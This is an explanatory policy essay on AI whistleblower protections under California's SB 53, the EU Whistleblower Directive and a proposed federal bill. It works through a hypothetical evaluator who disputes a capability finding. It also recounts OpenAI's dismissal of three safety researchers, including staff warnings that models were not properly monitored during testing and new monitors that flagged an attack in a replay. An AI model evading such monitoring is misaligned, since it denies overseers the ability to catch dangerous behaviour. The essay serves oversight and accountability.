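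It is unclear how many people SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could include anyone working on information security, while a narrow one could include only staff who deal with catastrophic risks. The institute thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition "quite narrow". Someone who runs dangerous-capability tests should qualify on either reading, because the harm they test for would be a critical safety incident if it happened.

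SB 53 protects covered employees who report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, or that the developer has violated the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and incidents. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one of these things, but is still protected if that reasonable belief turns out to be mistaken.

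The report must go to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of any law, including SB 53, to a government agency or a superior, but it does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

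| Person | Reporting a danger that breaks no law | Reporting a breach of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee of the developer | Not protected | Protected under the older law |
| Contractor | Not protected, unless a court treats the person as an employee | Not protected, with the same exception |
| Outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |

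The last two rows matter because developers often use contractors for red-teaming and evaluation. An outside firm that measured a model's hacking ability and disagreed with the developer's rating would have no protection under SB 53 if the developer ended its contract. The law also does not clearly protect anyone who goes to the press.

Large developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report either kind of concern anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates, and every quarter it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. This could bring a disputed finding to a board that would otherwise see only the conclusion. However, the Institute for Law & AI points out that nothing explicitly forbids a company from trying to identify the person behind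 an anonymous report.

If a developer retaliates, the employee can sue. The employee first has to show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees when deciding whether to do so. The order stays in force during an appeal.

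Lawyers disagree about what an employee can recover for retaliation. The section, as FindLaw publishes it, mentions attorney's fees but not damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says covered employees can recover damages for any harm they suffer, while Tech Policy Press expects litigation over what relief is available. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million do not apply to retaliation, for which the general Labor Code sets a penalty of at most $10,000. The maximum penalty for misdescribing a finding is therefore a hundred times the maximum for punishing the employee who reported it, although a lawsuit by the employee could raise the cost of retaliation.

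### An evaluator who thinks the finding is wrong

Suppose an evaluator at a large Californian developer tests whether a new model can fix failed laboratory protocols. The developer decided in advance that a score below 50% would count towards a finding of "not reached". With the standard limit of one million tokens, the model scores 38%. The evaluator repeats the test with a limit of ten million, and the model scores 57%. The committee considers the second result, decides that few novices would pay for so much computing, and records "not reached". The evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. She knows of nobody planning an attack and doesn't think one is imminent.

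She is almost certainly a covered employee, and SB 53 does not require the danger to be imminent. But she must have reasonable cause to believe that it is specific and substantial. Using the earlier illustration, suppose that an unprotected model past the threshold would raise the annual probability of an event as deadly as COVID-19 by one in ten thousand. On her estimate, the added probability is

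0.30 × 0.0001 = 0.00003

or about 1 in 33,000 a year. Governments recorded roughly seven million deaths from COVID-19, so the expected toll is about 210 deaths a year. Her lawyer would emphasise the 210 deaths, and the company's lawyer would reply that a danger with odds of 1 in 33,000 is not substantial and that she cannot specify who would carry out the attack or how. The statute does not settle which of them is right, and few employees would stake a career on the answer.

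Her other option is to report a violation. A wrong finding alone does not violate SB 53, so she would need to connect her disagreement to a broken promise or a misleading statement. If the developer's framework commits it to testing with the resources a realistic attacker could have, the one-million-token limit might breach that commitment. If the transparency report describes the model as well below the threshold and leaves out the 57%, she might reasonably think it misleading. She would be protected without having to prove either claim.

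But a staff member's objection could do the most good before the release, when there may be no public statement for her to challenge.

She could use the anonymous channel, which requires only a good-faith belief. But if she was one of three people who knew about the second test, her managers could easily guess who had complained. The Institute for Law & AI identifies a gap here, because the protection against retaliation also requires reasonable cause. Someone could use the channel properly, be identified and fired by the company, and have no claim under this section because a court found their belief unreasonable.

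SB 53 therefore protects an evaluator best if she can present a disagreement about probability as an accusation that her employer broke a rule. That is riskier for her and makes her managers more defensive. Legislators could fix much of this by requiring the confidential summaries that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services to include any written dissent from staff who worked on the assessment. This would add little work for developers and let the evaluator state her view without accusing anyone. The office is not currently among the authorities to which a covered employee can report a danger that breaks no law.

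### European and federal law

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. It covers more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. The Institute for Law & AI notes that it also protects relatives, which would matter around San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

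The directive is narrower in one respect, because it covers breaches of law but not dangers as such. The evaluator could still be covered, because EU law requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk, so an inadequate assessment can be a breach. The EU Code of Practice also expects signatories to tell workers each year about their whistleblower policies and not to retaliate against those who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

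The directive sometimes protects people who go public, which SB 53 does not clearly do. It normally protects them only if they first reported the problem to an authority and got no appropriate response, usually within three months. They can skip this step if the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, but the evaluator sees no such danger. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it would probably not help her if she works in California under an American contract.

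The main federal proposal in the United States is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025. It would protect contractors as well as employees. Workers could report a company's failure to respond properly to a serious danger, whatever number of deaths it might cause, and could take their reports to Congress. Those who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue in federal court for their jobs back and twice their lost pay. The bill went to committee, and no federal law offered this protection when SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

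Under the bill, the evaluator would still have to argue that the danger was substantial and specific, but she could report it to more recipients. No federal agency has established authority over these risks, so it is unclear what would happen after she did.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a company has punished dissent. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

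The three researchers published a letter on 8 October, and OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details.

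Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face.

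OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The company reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three deny having shared confidential information outside OpenAI. In its reply to Congress, OpenAI had cited Redwood's and METR's assessments of the Hugging Face incident as independent research, according to a letter on Rep. Casar's office website.

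OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Weights and training methods are worth stealing, and the dismissals came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Disappearing messages prevent a company from checking later what its staff have shared. The reason Wang says she was given is also unrelated to outside evaluation, so the three cases may not share a cause.

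But OpenAI has not shown that the researchers disclosed anything harmful, and a reason given only in conversation is hard to test. Under SB 53, an employer could need clear and convincing evidence of an independent reason, but only if the employee had first made a protected report. The published accounts do not establish that any of the three researchers made one. Talking to METR would not count, because the law does not list outside evaluators as recipients, even those the developer has invited in.

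None of the public accounts mentions a disagreement over a capability determination. OpenAI had given Astra its most severe cybersecurity rating a month before the dismissals. In their letter, the researchers urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its promise to give outside evaluators a place inside the company. The first request concerns whether safeguards are good enough, and the second who can check a finding. The researchers also denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to *The Information*, a news outlet, and feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving evaluators less access.

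Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make future determinations less reliable if they discourage others from objecting. Suppose that six employees have seen the evidence for a "not reached" finding and that the odds that it is wrong are 1 to 4. If it is wrong, each has a 50% chance of noticing. Assume for simplicity that they judge independently and that nobody objects to a correct finding. If 90% of those who notice a mistake speak up, the chance that all six stay silent about a wrong finding is

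(1 − 0.50 × 0.90)⁶ ≈ 0.03

and their silence lowers the odds of a mistake to about 1 to 144. If fear reduces the share who speak up to 10%, the chance of silence is

(1 − 0.50 × 0.10)⁶ ≈ 0.74

and the odds fall only to about 1 to 5. Executives who hear no objections would then have learned almost nothing, though they might feel just as reassured. Real colleagues influence one another, so silence is worth less than this in both cases.

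The researchers wrote that the abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". As interested parties, they may overstate the effect, but their claim is credible because OpenAI left its remaining staff to guess which conduct had led to the dismissals. The company could reduce the damage without revealing secrets by stating what staff may tell an approved evaluator and through which channels.

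*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI about the case on 29 October. The representatives asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

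The lawmakers also cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's reply to Congress on 31 August did not mention these warnings.

On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. A replay is easier than live detection because the engineers already know what happened, but the result supports the two employees' complaint that better monitoring was needed. Their warning also shows that an internal channel can carry a concern to the people in charge, as designed, without leading to any change.

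SB 53 protects employees who take such a warning to a "federal authority" but doesn't define the term, and the Institute for Law & AI cautions that it may not include members of Congress.
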